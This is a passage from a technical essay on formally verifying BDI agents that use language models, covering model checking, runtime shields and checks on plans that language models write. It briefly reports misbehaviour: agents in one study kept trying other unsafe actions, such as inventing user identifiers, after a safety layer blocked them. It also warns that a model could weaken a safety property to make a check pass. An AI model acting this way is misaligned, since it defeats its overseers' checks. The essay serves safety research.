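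For safety, they rely on a transparent design, in which people can read the agent's beliefs and plans and can add a plan to prevent unwanted behaviour without retraining anything. But the agent now uses a neural network to get from beliefs to a plan, so a person who reads both can't tell which plan it will select. A model checker could replace the inference model with one that answers yes or no arbitrarily, but it could then prove only properties that hold whichever plan for a goal the agent selects. The care robot's property about calling for help would fail, because the robot might call without believing that Anna had fallen.

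*Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a research project outline, proposes rebuilding NatBDI in an existing BDI framework, with Gwendolen as one candidate. Its four milestones cover implementation and evaluation, but not verification. Moving to Gwendolen would make the AJPF model checker available, but verification would still be difficult as long as a neural network tests the plan contexts.

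### Choosing moves and writing plans

In other systems, the language model makes the decision itself. *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) describes a library for ASTRA, another language based on AgentSpeak. The library lets a plan, as one of its steps, send a language model a prompt that can include the agent's beliefs, and extract values from the reply. The rest of the plan is ordinary agent code, but it acts on a value that comes from the model.

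The team tried this on noughts and crosses. A program that always takes the first free square consistently beat the language model, which sometimes chose occupied squares. Asking the model to evaluate its own moves did not help, because it sometimes rejected a move that would have stopped the opponent from winning, and sometimes rejected every available move. A version that first asked whether the position could be lost won consistently, but started losing again when the team ran the same code on a later day. In a block-stacking task, the model produced a correct plan for the tower a, b, c but failed on b, a, d. The noughts-and-crosses trials used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would play.

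Collier and colleagues conclude that language models are easy to connect to agent languages but make inconsistent decisions. They do not claim that their agents are verifiable. A symbolic core could still help with the occupied squares, because the agent already has beliefs about which squares are taken. The simple opponent uses these beliefs to find a free square, but in the published sketch of the language-model player, the plan passes on the recommended square without checking that it is free. An engineer could add a condition that the agent plays a square only if it believes the square is free, then verify that this holds for every possible recommendation. This would prevent the agent from knowingly making an illegal move, although the agent would still play badly.

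The language model does far more in the University of Utah agent, which Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson described in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (May 2026). The model extracts beliefs and a desire from the user's question, and turns the desire into an intention with a condition for success. It then receives the entire plan library in a prompt and looks for a suitable plan. If it finds none, it writes one, as in Battistini's (2025) plan generator for the JaKtA agent language, described in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*. The model also carries out each step, using web search, a command line and a file reader.

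Lawton and colleagues present BDI theory as a framework for "verifiable reasoning". In their system, verification means checking results while the agent runs. Every step of a plan has a postcondition, a statement that should be true once the step is complete. A separate part of the program checks the postcondition and ignores the model's own report of success. It tries three methods in order:

1. It checks whether a belief with a certain name exists. This covers about 90 per cent of postconditions.
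2. If that method does not apply, the language model translates the postcondition and the beliefs into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog interpreter evaluates them.
3. If translation into Prolog is not possible either, a language model judges whether the postcondition holds.

The simplest method is fast and always gives the same answer for the same beliefs, but it establishes only that a value exists. One test question asked how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The plan had to find his speed and store it as `denominator`, with the postcondition that `denominator` is known. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead. That value also satisfied the postcondition, and the agent answered with a tiny fraction of an hour.

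The team tested the agent, using a model with 8 billion parameters, on 53 of the easier questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. It answered five correctly in a single pass, and seven when it had three rounds and feedback on its wrong answers. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to poor web searches and unsuitable tool choices, and say the results therefore do not measure the value of the BDI design. The results also do not show that the agent is reliable.

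A model checker could verify little here, because a series of prompts has replaced the reasoner that collects plans, tests their contexts and selects one. Only the loop that runs the steps in order and checks the postconditions remains in ordinary code. One could verify that this loop never starts a step before the steps it depends on have passed their checks, but this would not show whether the plan is sensible. LUMI, by Asaf, Guarasci and colleagues, instead combines planning assisted by a language model with fuzzy reasoning, in which statements can be true to a degree.

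### Treating the model as a fallible sensor

Jaime's *HADD* (Hybrid Agents with Deterministic Decisions) is intended to confine the language model to perception and leave the decisions to conventional code. It starts from an assumption in a 1995 paper by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, which described the basic loop of a BDI interpreter. Rao and Georgeff assumed that the interpreter's sensors are reasonably accurate, but noted that this may sometimes fail to hold. Jaime argues that the assumption fails systematically when the sensor is a language model, which can produce fluent and confident statements that are false.

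The design adds three components to the interpreter's loop. An adapter adjusts the confidence attached to each language model output based on the customer and document type. A gate then decides whether the output may become a belief. Before the agent acts, a third component checks whether the plan is permitted and based on accepted evidence. In a separate description, Jaime says the gate checks for outdated information, too few sources, and contradictions.

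If the care robot's camera output produces `fallen(anna)` while a floor sensor reports nothing, such a gate could hold the belief back until another source confirms it. But Anna is the only source for a spoken refusal. If the language model misreads her words as a refusal, the resulting predicate is recent and contradicts nothing. Requiring a second source would block this error along with every genuine refusal.

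HADD states several theorems. The central one is that the adapter changes only a percept's confidence value, so the interpreter keeps its original properties. This usefully limits what the adapter can break. But a false statement passes through the adapter with its content unchanged, so the agent is protected from it only if the gate then rejects it.

One version of *HADD* states a theorem that every executed action has proper evidence and permission, provided the set of checks run before action is complete. The updated version claims only that every executed action has a recorded verdict from the declared checks, under the same condition. This weaker claim is easier to defend because a verdict can be recorded even when it is wrong. Jaime leaves open, as a conjecture, whether the declared checks cover every kind of false output.

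Jaime also proposes a formula for the gate, which puts the probability of detecting an error at `1 − e^(−λN)` or higher. A bound of this form follows if N checks each have the same independent chance of catching the error. With a 50 per cent chance each, five checks would catch about 97 per cent of errors. The calculation fails if the checks share a weakness. For example, if all five accept a mistranscription of Anna's words, they would catch none of the errors it causes.

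In the reported test, the reference implementation had a true-positive rate of 1.0 and a false-positive rate of 0.0 on 30 documents. According to the same description, the checks currently raise false alarms on common vocabulary, and this must be fixed before any meaningful quantitative evaluation. That is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of zero. The test is better evidence that the components run together than that they can distinguish true statements from false ones.

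### A separate module for norms

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes GRACE, a container that controls what an AI agent may do and is meant for agents "of virtually any design". GRACE is not itself a BDI architecture. It could contain a BDI agent, but it could also contain a language model with no explicit beliefs or plans.

The container has three modules. The Moral Module uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to determine which general courses of action are permissible. The Decision-Making Module contains the agent, which selects concrete actions within those limits. The Guard monitors and enforces compliance. Like the ethical layer of Bremner and colleagues, the design keeps moral rules separate from ordinary task decisions, but Bremner and colleagues used a BDI agent as their decision module and model-checked it.

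The worked example, a therapy assistant based on a language model, illustrates how people could understand, contest and refine the assistant's behaviour. The GRACE paper states that the system's symbolic representation supports formal verification and statistical guarantees. This means that someone could verify properties of the representation, which is different from having proved a particular one. Any such proof would also depend on how the Moral Module learns the facts of a case. For example, a rule that applies when a patient is in danger has no effect if nothing informs the module of the danger.

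### What the claims rest on

| System | Role of the language model | Claim about reliability or verifiability | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBDI | Translates messages in both directions | The agent's vocabulary restricts the model, and people can inspect the agents more easily | Translation tests and case studies |
| NatBDI | Judges whether plan contexts follow from beliefs | People can scrutinise the agent's beliefs and plans | Appeal to BDI structure, with performance tests in a simulation |
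| astra-langchain4j | Answers prompts within plans, including choices of action | No claim of verifiability, and a warning about inconsistent decisions | Informal trials |
| Utah agent | Extracts beliefs, selects and writes plans, carries out steps | "Verifiable reasoning" | Checks while the agent runs, and a test on 53 questions |
| HADD | Provides percepts | The gate can detect unsupported output before it becomes a belief, and the interpreter keeps its original properties | Stated theorems and a test on 30 documents |
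| GRACE | Is the contained agent in the therapy example | Supports formal verification and statistical guarantees | Appeal to symbolic representation and a worked example |

None of the teams that built the five BDI systems reports model-checking its system's symbolic core with a language model attached. Such a result may exist for another system.

ChatBDI would be a reasonable place to attempt verification. A model checker cannot run the language model on every sentence a person might type, but an engineer could replace the model with an environment that delivers every message formed from the agent's vocabulary, with every performative. She would have to limit some values, because a bid can contain any number and the checker needs a finite set, and include the plans that the interpreter adds. Within those limits, the guarantee would be relative to the agent's beliefs. For example, a care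 robot could be guaranteed to call for help only when it believes someone has fallen, even if its translator got only 17.5 per cent of messages right.

### Inspectable agents and verified agents

Part of the argument for using BDI agents with language models is transparency. A developer can read a BDI agent's reasons directly, whereas a neural network's reasons for an output are spread over millions or billions of numbers. Gatti and colleagues add that their chat window makes debugging easier by letting developers follow messages between agents in ordinary language.

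A developer who inspects an agent, however, sees only its present state or the record of one run, while a model checker covers every run that the agent's environment allows. The satellite agent's plans were also readable, but its developers found the gaps only by model checking.

Inspection is also less direct in some of the hybrids. When a ChatBDI user wants an explanation of a plan, the interpreter retrieves the plan and an unverified language model describes it. The description might leave out a condition in the plan's context, but developers can avoid this by reading the plan itself. They can also read the Utah agent's plans, but there are many of them, and the model reviews and rewrites them after every few tasks. A run on 53 questions produced a library of 52 plans.

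Defenders of the BDI design can reply that traceable beliefs help to locate faults even without a proof. Suppose the care robot calls an ambulance for Anna although she said she didn't want one. If the log contains no belief `refuses_help(anna)` at the time of the call, the translator failed to deliver her refusal. If the belief was present, the fault lies in the plans or the reasoner. Faults in an agent that consisted only of a language model could not be separated this way.

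In the Utah experiment, the run that searched for the speed of light and another run on the same question both counted as wrong. The first needed a better search. The stored record showed that the other had found the correct speed and distance and calculated 16.95 thousand hours, so it only needed to round its answer to the expected 17. Deconto and colleagues keep similar records for investigators.

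Jason labels a belief with the agent that sent it, and ChatBDI forwards a translated message as if it came directly from the human. If the translator turns Anna's question into the statement that she has fallen, the robot's belief base will list Anna as the source of that statement, and anyone relying on the belief base alone would blame her for the translator's error. To trace the error, the system must also store her original words and the version of the model that translated them.

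This reply is a good reason to prefer a BDI agent to an opaque one, but it does not justify calling the agent verified. A fault found in a log has usually already affected someone. The log can guide the repair and provide new test cases, and a model checker can then establish whether the repaired plans still have the required properties.

### Verifying the conversation

In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) propose verifying what a language-model agent says over the course of a conversation. They argue that such agents contradict themselves and abandon earlier commitments, and that checking single statements cannot detect this. The paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas and offers a framework with a small example, but no implementation.

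A verification agent either questions the language model directly or observes its conversation with a person. The framework recognises three kinds of move. A participant can open a topic, assert a conclusion with its supporting reasons, or close the conversation. A function f converts each assertion into a logical rule, and together these rules form the dialogue theory Σ_D. The verifier combines it with the rules of the conversation, Σ_P, and the required properties, Σ_V, and checks that no contradiction follows:

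`Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥`

Suppose a care assistant asserts that a resident who says she is fine needs no help, and later that nobody has to check on a resident who needs no help. Together, these rules imply that nobody has to check on a resident who says she is fine. If the home's requirements forbid that conclusion, the verifier should report a violation, even though the problem isn't visible in either rule alone.

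The result depends on the logic, which Nieves and colleagues do not specify. Here p means "she says she is fine", q means "she needs no help" and r means "nobody has to check on her". In ordinary propositional logic, the rules `p → q`, `q → r` and `p → ¬r` do not contradict one another, because all three can be true when p is false. A contradiction follows only if p is added as a fact. A working verifier would have to add such facts or use a logic that can express that r must not be derivable from p.

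Even with a suitable logic, consistency is a limited test. If the assistant wrongly states that Anna refused help and repeats this throughout the conversation, the verifier detects no inconsistency. The basic check also covers only a conversation that has already taken place, so it works more like a monitor than a model checker. Nieves and colleagues want future tools to also explore the possible continuations of a dialogue, which would bring the method closer to the exhaustive analysis that AJPF performs on agent programs.

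Like the care robot's translator, the function f must turn free text into logical statements before any reasoning can begin. Nieves and colleagues describe doing this reliably as an open challenge. If f drops the word "not" from one of the assistant's sentences, the verifier may report a contradiction in a consistent conversation or miss a real one.

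## Does it matter whether the language model works before deployment or during operation?

The timing matters because a model checker proves a property of one particular program, and the language model may keep affecting that program after the proof is finished. An engineer can switch the language model off after using it to draft the agent. She can also keep it running during operation, either to supply percepts to a fixed program, as the care robot's translator does, or to change the agent's plans, as in the University of Utah agent.

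| Role of the language model | What the proof covers | When the proof lapses | What needs checking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the program, specification or environment before deployment | The finished files, whoever wrote them | Someone edits a file, or a percept arrives that the environment left out | The edited or incomplete file |
| Supplies percepts to a fixed program | The program's choices for every listed combination of percepts | The output leaves the list or breaks an assumption of the proof | The broken assumption, and the translator's error rate whenever the model changes |
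| Changes the program during operation | The version that existed at the time of the proof | The first change that could affect the property | The changed program, unless someone shows that the change is harmless |

### Proving the wrong property

A language model that only drafts the program can be quite unreliable without doing harm. If it writes a bad plan, the model checker returns a counterexample and someone repairs the plan. *PAT-Agent* (2025) automates this loop. A language model turns a description of a system into a formal model and uses the checker's output to correct it. Verification eventually succeeded on all 40 test tasks.

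The checker offers no such protection against a mistake in the specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. A gap in the environment is just as hard to notice. If the drafted environment never delivers `fallen(anna)` and `refuses_help(anna)` together, AJPF never examines the case in which Anna has fallen and refuses help.

Suppose the care home's rule is "never call help against a refusal". In terms of the robot's beliefs, it can be written as

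`□¬(A call_help(anna) ∧ B refuses_help(anna))`

At no moment has the robot just called help for Anna while believing that she refuses. A language model that takes "never" to mean "not always" could produce this instead:

`¬□(A call_help(anna) ∧ B refuses_help(anna))`

The two formulas differ only in the scope of the negation. But the second is true of any run with at least one moment when the robot is not calling against a refusal, and every run meets that condition at its first moment, before the robot has done anything.

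Now suppose the drafted program omits the condition `not refuses_help(P)` from its first plan, so the robot calls for help for everyone who falls. This program fails when AJPF checks it against the correct formula, and AJPF returns a run in which both percepts arrive and the robot calls for help. The program passes if AJPF uses the other formula, and that proof is valid even though the robot will still call an ambulance over Anna's objections.

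An engineer can catch this mistake by running the checker on a program she knows to be bad, since a formula that lets it through can't express the rule. A subtler mistake would survive that test. If Anna refuses and then falls silent, most people would take her refusal to stand until she changes her mind. The correct-looking formula covers only the moments when the robot holds the belief, and a Gwendolen agent drops the belief once the translator stops reporting it. A lasting refusal needs another operator, W, where `φ W ψ` means that φ holds until ψ does, or for ever if ψ never does:

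`□(B refuses_help(anna) → (¬A call_help(anna) W B accepts_help(anna)))`

If we ignore refusals that arrive just after a call, the original care robot satisfies the first formula but violates this one. AJPF would return a run in which Anna is on the floor throughout, the translator reports her refusal in one round and nothing in the next, and the robot then calls.

Language models make mistakes of this kind. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, shows GPT-4o dropping an implicit "until" from a requirement. It calls formulas with correct syntax but the wrong meaning "silent failures". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorts 137 errors from its failed translations by type. In 32 cases the formula omitted part of the requirement, in 18 it lacked a temporal operator,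 and in 23 it could be true even though the requirement was violated. Only two were syntax errors, which a parser would have caught.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task and the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote planning problems with valid syntax 96.1 per cent of the time and the right meaning 24.8 per cent of the time. For temporal logic, it cites a 2023 system that was right in 44.4 per cent of cases on its own and 86.1 per cent when a person helped to resolve ambiguities. Current models probably do better on both tasks.

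People also get these formulas wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that learners and researchers, including some who work in formal methods, made similar errors, most often when translating English into logic. Formulas written by an engineer instead of a language model would therefore still need review. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating verified properties back into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. A literal translation of the formula with the misplaced negation would begin "it is not always the case that", and a carer would probably object. A language model doing the translation might change the phrase back to "never" and hide the error. The missing "until" is harder to spot, because "the robot never calls help while it believes Anna refuses" sounds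 right.

### Translating plans for NuSMV

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write both the system model and the property. They gave it plans in ordinary English and asked for a Kripke structure, which consists of states, the initial states, the permitted transitions, and labels for the facts true in each state. The language model wrote this structure in the input format of NuSMV, a model checker.

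Each fact becomes a variable that is true or false. Each action changes some of these variables, but only if its preconditions hold. An extra variable, `stage`, steps through the actions in order. The property is `◇goal`, meaning that the plan eventually reaches its goal. If a plan skips a necessary step, a later action has no effect, the goal never becomes true, and NuSMV rejects the plan.

The test plans came from a version of PlanBench, a planning benchmark, simplified so that the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". GPT-4o and GPT-5 each received one worked example. For comparison, both models also classified the plans directly, without NuSMV.

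| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy where there was a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

The cases without a verdict are mostly files that NuSMV could not process. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV to about 89 per cent. Most of its remaining errors were rejections of valid plans. It rejected about 7 per cent of the valid plans that received a verdict, while 99.4 per cent of the plans it passed were valid.

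Both models did better without the model checker, and GPT-5 took a third of the time. Ramani and colleagues correctly reply that a direct judgement carries no formal guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee applies to a structure and a property that the same language model wrote, so one misunderstanding can affect both. The team saw cases in which GPT-5's structure passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent. They don't say how many, and they leave classifying the errors to future work.

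The accuracy figures don't show whether the language model translated the plans correctly, because NuSMV can give the right answer from a wrong translation. For example, if the language model omits a precondition that the plan happens to meet, NuSMV still correctly passes the plan. A person can read the translated file and correct it, which is most useful when they are verifying one program before deployment and much less useful when an agent writes a new plan every few minutes.

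### Replacing the translator

When the language model only supplies percepts, the care home can replace it without repeating the proof, which is convenient because providers update their models often. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) describes language models as opaque and continually updated, and considers formal verification before deployment impractical.

The care home still has to repeat its tests on each new version of the translator, because the proof would not reveal that a new version misreads "I'd rather you didn't" as small talk instead of a refusal.

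### Changing the program while it runs

*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) discusses a Mars rover that changes its own plans without a language model. The proposed agent, an extension of Gwendolen, keeps a description of each action's preconditions and expected effects. If driving between two points keeps failing, a planner looks for a replacement, such as a different route. If that takes too much time or energy, the agent learns a new description of the action, and the planner patches the plan.

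The team assumes that the patched agent must be verified again with AJPF. They suspect that a new action with the same effects as the old one may not need a new proof, but leave the exact conditions to further research. Their position paper gives no measurements of how long the repeated verification takes.

A rover may have time to wait for a proof, but a care robot can't wait while a resident is on the floor. Each proof for Bremner and colleagues' ethical layer took at least 64 hours when there were three tasks to choose from. The Utah agent reviews its plans every few tasks, so a proof that slow would probably be out of date before it finished. Dantas and colleagues suggest verifying plan templates in advance and then checking only that each generated plan fits its template, but they list this as an open problem.

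Of the 38 studies in their survey, 15 check plans before execution, 8 check actions during execution, 6 analyse what happened afterwards, and 9 have no definite moment of verification. Checks before execution can still take place after deployment, since an agent can write a plan during operation and check it before acting. But most of those 15 methods need a finite workflow specified in advance, so they cannot handle agents that decide each step after seeing the result of the last. Methods that check during execution can handle such agents, but their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

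The survey covers little work on translators because it excludes papers in which the language model is an incidental language component of an otherwise classical system. A translator attached to a verified BDI agent nearly fits that description. The survey's proportions are also approximate. When the team repeated its search, it found 11 eligible papers missing from the survey, and all three reviewers rejected 3 papers that the survey includes.

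### Supervising a BDI agent as it runs

Runtime verification checks a single execution against a formal property while the program is running. It does not cover other possible runs, but it works even if the program has just changed. *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (2023) applied it to BDI agents by wrapping selected plans in safety shields, which detect violations and try another way of carrying out the task. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2025) instead suspend the intention and resume it later.

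A programmer attaches a temporal property to a plan. While the plan runs, the shield records every belief and goal that the agent adds or removes, including changes caused by other plans and other agents. Ferrando and Cardoso exclude actions from monitoring because an action's effects are often irreversible, and recovering from them takes domain knowledge. Their implementation checks the property before each step of the plan and suspends the intention if the check fails.

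What happens next depends on the cause. If the plan's own next step would break the property, the shield holds the step back until some other event makes it acceptable. If the cause lies outside the plan, the system generates a recovery shield, which specifies when the intention may resume. Suppose the recorded events are e₁ to eₙ and the property first fails at eⱼ. The recovery condition requires the reversal of every event from that point on:

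`ψ = undo(eⱼ) ∧ … ∧ undo(eₙ)`

Here `undo(+b)` is `◇(−b)`, so an added belief must eventually disappear, and `undo(−b)` is `◇(+b)`. Goals work the same way.

In the case study, an assistant agent books a dentist's appointment for 15:00. The required property is that nobody blocks that time while the plan runs. The user then blocks it for a cinema trip with a friend, and the shield suspends the booking until the belief `blocked(15)` disappears, which is the recovery condition. When the friend cancels and the user unblocks the time, the booking resumes. In the published code, however, the plan's first step sends the request to the dentist, and the conflict arises about a second later. By then the dentist has probably received the request, and the shield can't withdraw it.

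Ferrando and Cardoso claim that the property holds again once the recovery condition does, but they omit the proofs for lack of space. On the usual reading of □, the claim fails in their own example. The property forbids adding `blocked(15)` at any time during the plan, and removing the belief later does not erase the addition from the record of events. A proof would need a rule that lets the removal cancel the addition. Ferrando and Cardoso do not claim that a suitable recovery condition always exists, so an intention may stay suspended permanently. They also assume that the agent observes every event relevant to the property.

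For the care robot, a shield could suspend a call if Anna refuses after the robot has announced the call but before it dials. The recovery condition would be that `refuses_help(anna)` disappears. Unless the engineer has stored the refusal until Anna withdraws it, this condition could be met as soon as she falls silent, and the robot would then dial. If the translator misses her refusal altogether, the shield would not suspend the call.

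Suspension can also leave the task undone. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of language-model agents in which a safety layer blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they kept trying other unsafe actions, such as inventing user identifiers. This is one study of two models. A suspended BDI intention waits instead of improvising, though waiting may be the greater danger if Anna is badly hurt.

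A shield can supervise a plan that a language model writes during operation only if the plan carries the annotation. Without it, other shields still record the beliefs and goals that the plan changes, but they cannot suspend the plan. Ordinary code would have to add the annotation to each new plan, because a language model could leave it out or repeat the mistake with "never".

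## Can plans written by a language model be checked before the agent adopts them?

Once a generated plan is in the library, a model checker can examine it like any other agent code. However, the check has to cover the whole enlarged library, and the agent has to wait for the result. A language model may also write conditions on beliefs that no sensor provides, or rely on goals for which the agent has no plan, which engineers rarely do.

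A generator for JaKtA, a BDI language for Kotlin programmers, uses a language model to write plans. Battistini described it in a master's thesis, and Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) in a conference paper with the same title. They leave the validation and verification of generated plans to future work.

### How the agent asks for a plan

A JaKtA agent can request plans from a language model in two ways. For on-demand generation, a programmer puts the action `generate_plan(E)` in the body of an existing plan to request a plan for event E. Reactive generation starts automatically when an event occurs and no plan applies. An ordinary agent's intention would fail at this point, but with reactive generation it fails only if the language model doesn't supply a usable plan.

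Reactive generation can remove a safeguard. Programmers sometimes leave a case without a plan on purpose. For example, a robot's only plan for opening a door might apply only when the robot believes nobody is behind it. Otherwise no plan applies and the robot does nothing. A reactive generator would treat this as a gap and prompt the language model for another way to open the door. The team also sketches a version that reacts only when the library has no plans at all for the goal, which might avoid the problem.

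The prompt contains seven kinds of information. Three depend on the agent's situation: the goal and its meaning; the goals, beliefs and actions the agent can have; and the ones it has now. The other four change little between requests: the purpose of the generation and its constraints, the AgentSpeak syntax, general advice on planning, and an explanation of BDI agents. The language model replies in a fixed layout, with separate fields for the event, conditions and operations, so that an ordinary parser can read the reply.

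AgentSpeak does not record what an action requires or achieves. The language model has to infer this from the action's name and from short descriptions that the programmer writes, such as "an obstacle is perceived in direction north". The programmer doesn't have to write the detailed action model that a classical planner needs, but the result depends on the wording of the prompt. Battistini notes that few generations succeeded when the prompt contained no hints or remarks.

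Ciatto and colleagues set four constraints on the new plans:

- No two of them may have both the same triggering event and the same context.
- They should reuse goals and beliefs that the agent already knows, where these help.
- They may also introduce new goals and beliefs.
- They may use only actions that the agent already has.

### Twenty runs on a grid

The team tested reactive generation with an agent that had to reach its home on a simulated grid. The agent started without any plans and could perceive the free cells, obstacles and objects around it. The team gave four language models five attempts each. The table gives averages per run, except for the successes.

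| Model | Successes | Plans | Invented goals | Invented beliefs | Misused goals | Misused beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A goal or belief counts as misused if the plan's use of it does not fit the programmer's description. GPT-4.1 misused a goal about once per run and still reached home every time, so success does not show that a plan uses goals and beliefs as the programmer intended. Gemini wrote the largest number of general plans, which use variables instead of fixed directions, but succeeded only once. Based on the averages, the models invented a total of 16 goals and 13 beliefs in 20 runs.

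Five runs are too few to rank the models, because a difference between five successes and three could easily be due to chance. The team also had a language model rate how closely the plans resembled an expert's, and GPT-4.1's plans scored highest, at 0.60 out of 1. Such ratings need caution because the judge in Battistini's thesis, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave its highest score to one of its own answers.

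Providers have since replaced all four models, so these success rates are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. The experiment also did not measure how often an agent tried to walk into an obstacle, and a safety case would need that figure for any model.

### A plan that moves into an obstacle

Ciatto and colleagues also give the plans that a good generator should produce for this task. In the care robot's notation and with shorter variable names, they are:

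```
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, D)      <- move(D).
+!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _)  <- ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).
+?random_free_dir(D) : free(D) & D \== here.
```

If the object is in the agent's cell, the agent does nothing. If it perceives the object in direction D, it moves in that direction. Otherwise it picks a free direction, moves and tries again. The language model invented the goal `random_free_dir`, and the last plan comes from a second request to the model.

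These plans meet all four constraints, but the constraints do not cover what the plans do. For example, the last plan does not make the choice of direction random. If the interpreter searches the agent's beliefs in a fixed order, it may return the same kind of direction every time, and the agent could walk back and forth between two cells forever.

The plan with `move(D)` alone in its body has a more serious gap. Suppose the engineer requires that the agent never moves in a direction where it believes there is an obstacle. She writes one formula for each direction, such as

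`□(A move(north) → ¬B obstacle(north))`

If the environment can return any combination of percepts, AJPF will at some point deliver `there_is(home, north)` and `obstacle(north)` together. The plan's context mentions only the first, so the agent moves north and violates the property.

This counterexample is spurious if the running agent can never receive both percepts. In the published example a box stands in a cell that the agent also perceives as free, which suggests that objects and obstacles never share a cell. The engineer could then add an assumption about the environment:

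`□¬(P there_is(home, north) ∧ P obstacle(north))`

The assumption suits a simulated grid but not every real room, where the object might be a cup on a table that blocks the way. The assumption may also fail when a language model translates camera images into percepts, because the model could report the cup and the table in the same direction regardless of where they are.

Assumptions of this kind also make the check much smaller. With eight directions, the agent has eight possible `free` percepts, eight `obstacle` percepts, and nine for the location of home, including `here`. Without these assumptions, the 25 percepts give 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.6 million, each time the agent looks. If each direction is either free or blocked and home is in at most one place, 2,560 remain. If home is also never in a blocked cell, 1,536 remain. An engineer under time pressure therefore has a reason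 to accept assumptions that she cannot justify.

Even with the assumption in place, a Gwendolen version of the agent could fail the check. Suppose it enters a new cell while exploring and perceives home to the north. It may add this belief before it has removed `obstacle(north)`, which it acquired in the previous cell. If it then moves north, it violates the property although the way is clear. The assumption doesn't prevent this because it only rules out perceiving both at the same moment. To avoid the failure, the agent would have to finish updating its beliefs before choosing a plan.

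The formula can also raise a false alarm if the agent moves north correctly and then sees another obstacle ahead before its next action. A refusal just after a call would cause a similar false alarm for the care robot. To prevent the false alarm after a move, the engineer could make looking a separate action, `look`, that must follow every move before new percepts arrive.

Alternatively, she could repair the plan by adding `not obstacle(D)` to its context. Gwendolen collects new percepts only after taking the plan's first step, so the repaired plan needs no assumption about objects and obstacles. But no plan applies when the agent believes home and an obstacle lie in the same direction. With reactive generation, the agent would then query the language model for another plan, which might lack the new condition.

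### Beliefs that nothing can produce

The effect of an invented belief depends on whether the plan requires its presence or its absence. Suppose the language model adds the condition `path_clear(D)` to the plan for moving. If no percept, message, rule or other plan can produce this belief, the condition is never true and the plan never runs. The plan then passes every safety check because it can't violate anything.

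If the model writes `not path_blocked(D)` instead, negation as failure makes the condition always true, because the agent never believes `path_blocked(D)`. The condition looks like a sensible precaution but has no effect. A misspelling such as `not obstacles(D)` also never prevents a move. AJPF would still find the violation if the property used the original belief `obstacle`, but not if a language model had also written the property and used `path_blocked` there.

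Dead plans can also become executable later. ChatBDI builds its translator's vocabulary partly from the predicates in plan contexts. If an agent with a ChatBDI interface adopts a plan that tests `path_clear(D)`, the translator can start producing `path_clear(north)` from something a person types. The agent then acts on a predicate that no engineer has defined and that the model checker never supplied during verification.

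Invented goals are easier to detect. A plan that calls an undefined goal fails when it reaches that step, or triggers another request. Either outcome can be harmful if the plan has already acted, for example by unlocking a medicine cabinet before calling the undefined goal `fetch_dose`.

### An admission procedure

An agent could keep generated plans out of its library until they have passed the following checks.

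1. **Parse the reply.** Ordinary code converts it into plans and rejects anything it cannot read. This step can remove many candidates. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), 5,479 of 16,000 expected plans were missing because the model produced nothing, ran out of time or wrote something the parser could not turn into a plan. Constrained decoding could prevent many of the unreadable replies.
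2. **Check the vocabulary and the actions.** Every action must exist and have the right number and type of arguments. Every subgoal needs a plan, either in the library or among the new ones. Every belief in a context needs a source, including beliefs under `not`. The source may be a listed percept, a message, a rule, or a plan that adds the belief.
3. **Model-check the enlarged library.** The checker combines all the new plans with all the old ones and tests the agent's safety properties. It should also test that each new plan can run in some execution, because a plan that does nothing, or never starts, would otherwise pass.
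4. **Accept or reject the new plans together.** If a check fails, the language model can receive the counterexample and try again, up to a fixed limit. If the checker runs out of time, the agent rejects the plans.

The model-checking step also needs an updated environment, because the original covers only the percepts that the old plans used. If a new plan tests `door_open` and the environment never delivers it, the checker will treat the door as permanently closed. Code could automatically add the percepts in the new contexts, but it should add only those the running agent can receive. If the agent can't receive `path_clear(D)`, adding it to the environment would make a plan that can never run appear to work.

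The safety properties must come from a source other than the language model that writes the plans, and must stay fixed during retries. Otherwise the model could remove a counterexample by weakening the property.

### Why the new plan cannot be checked alone

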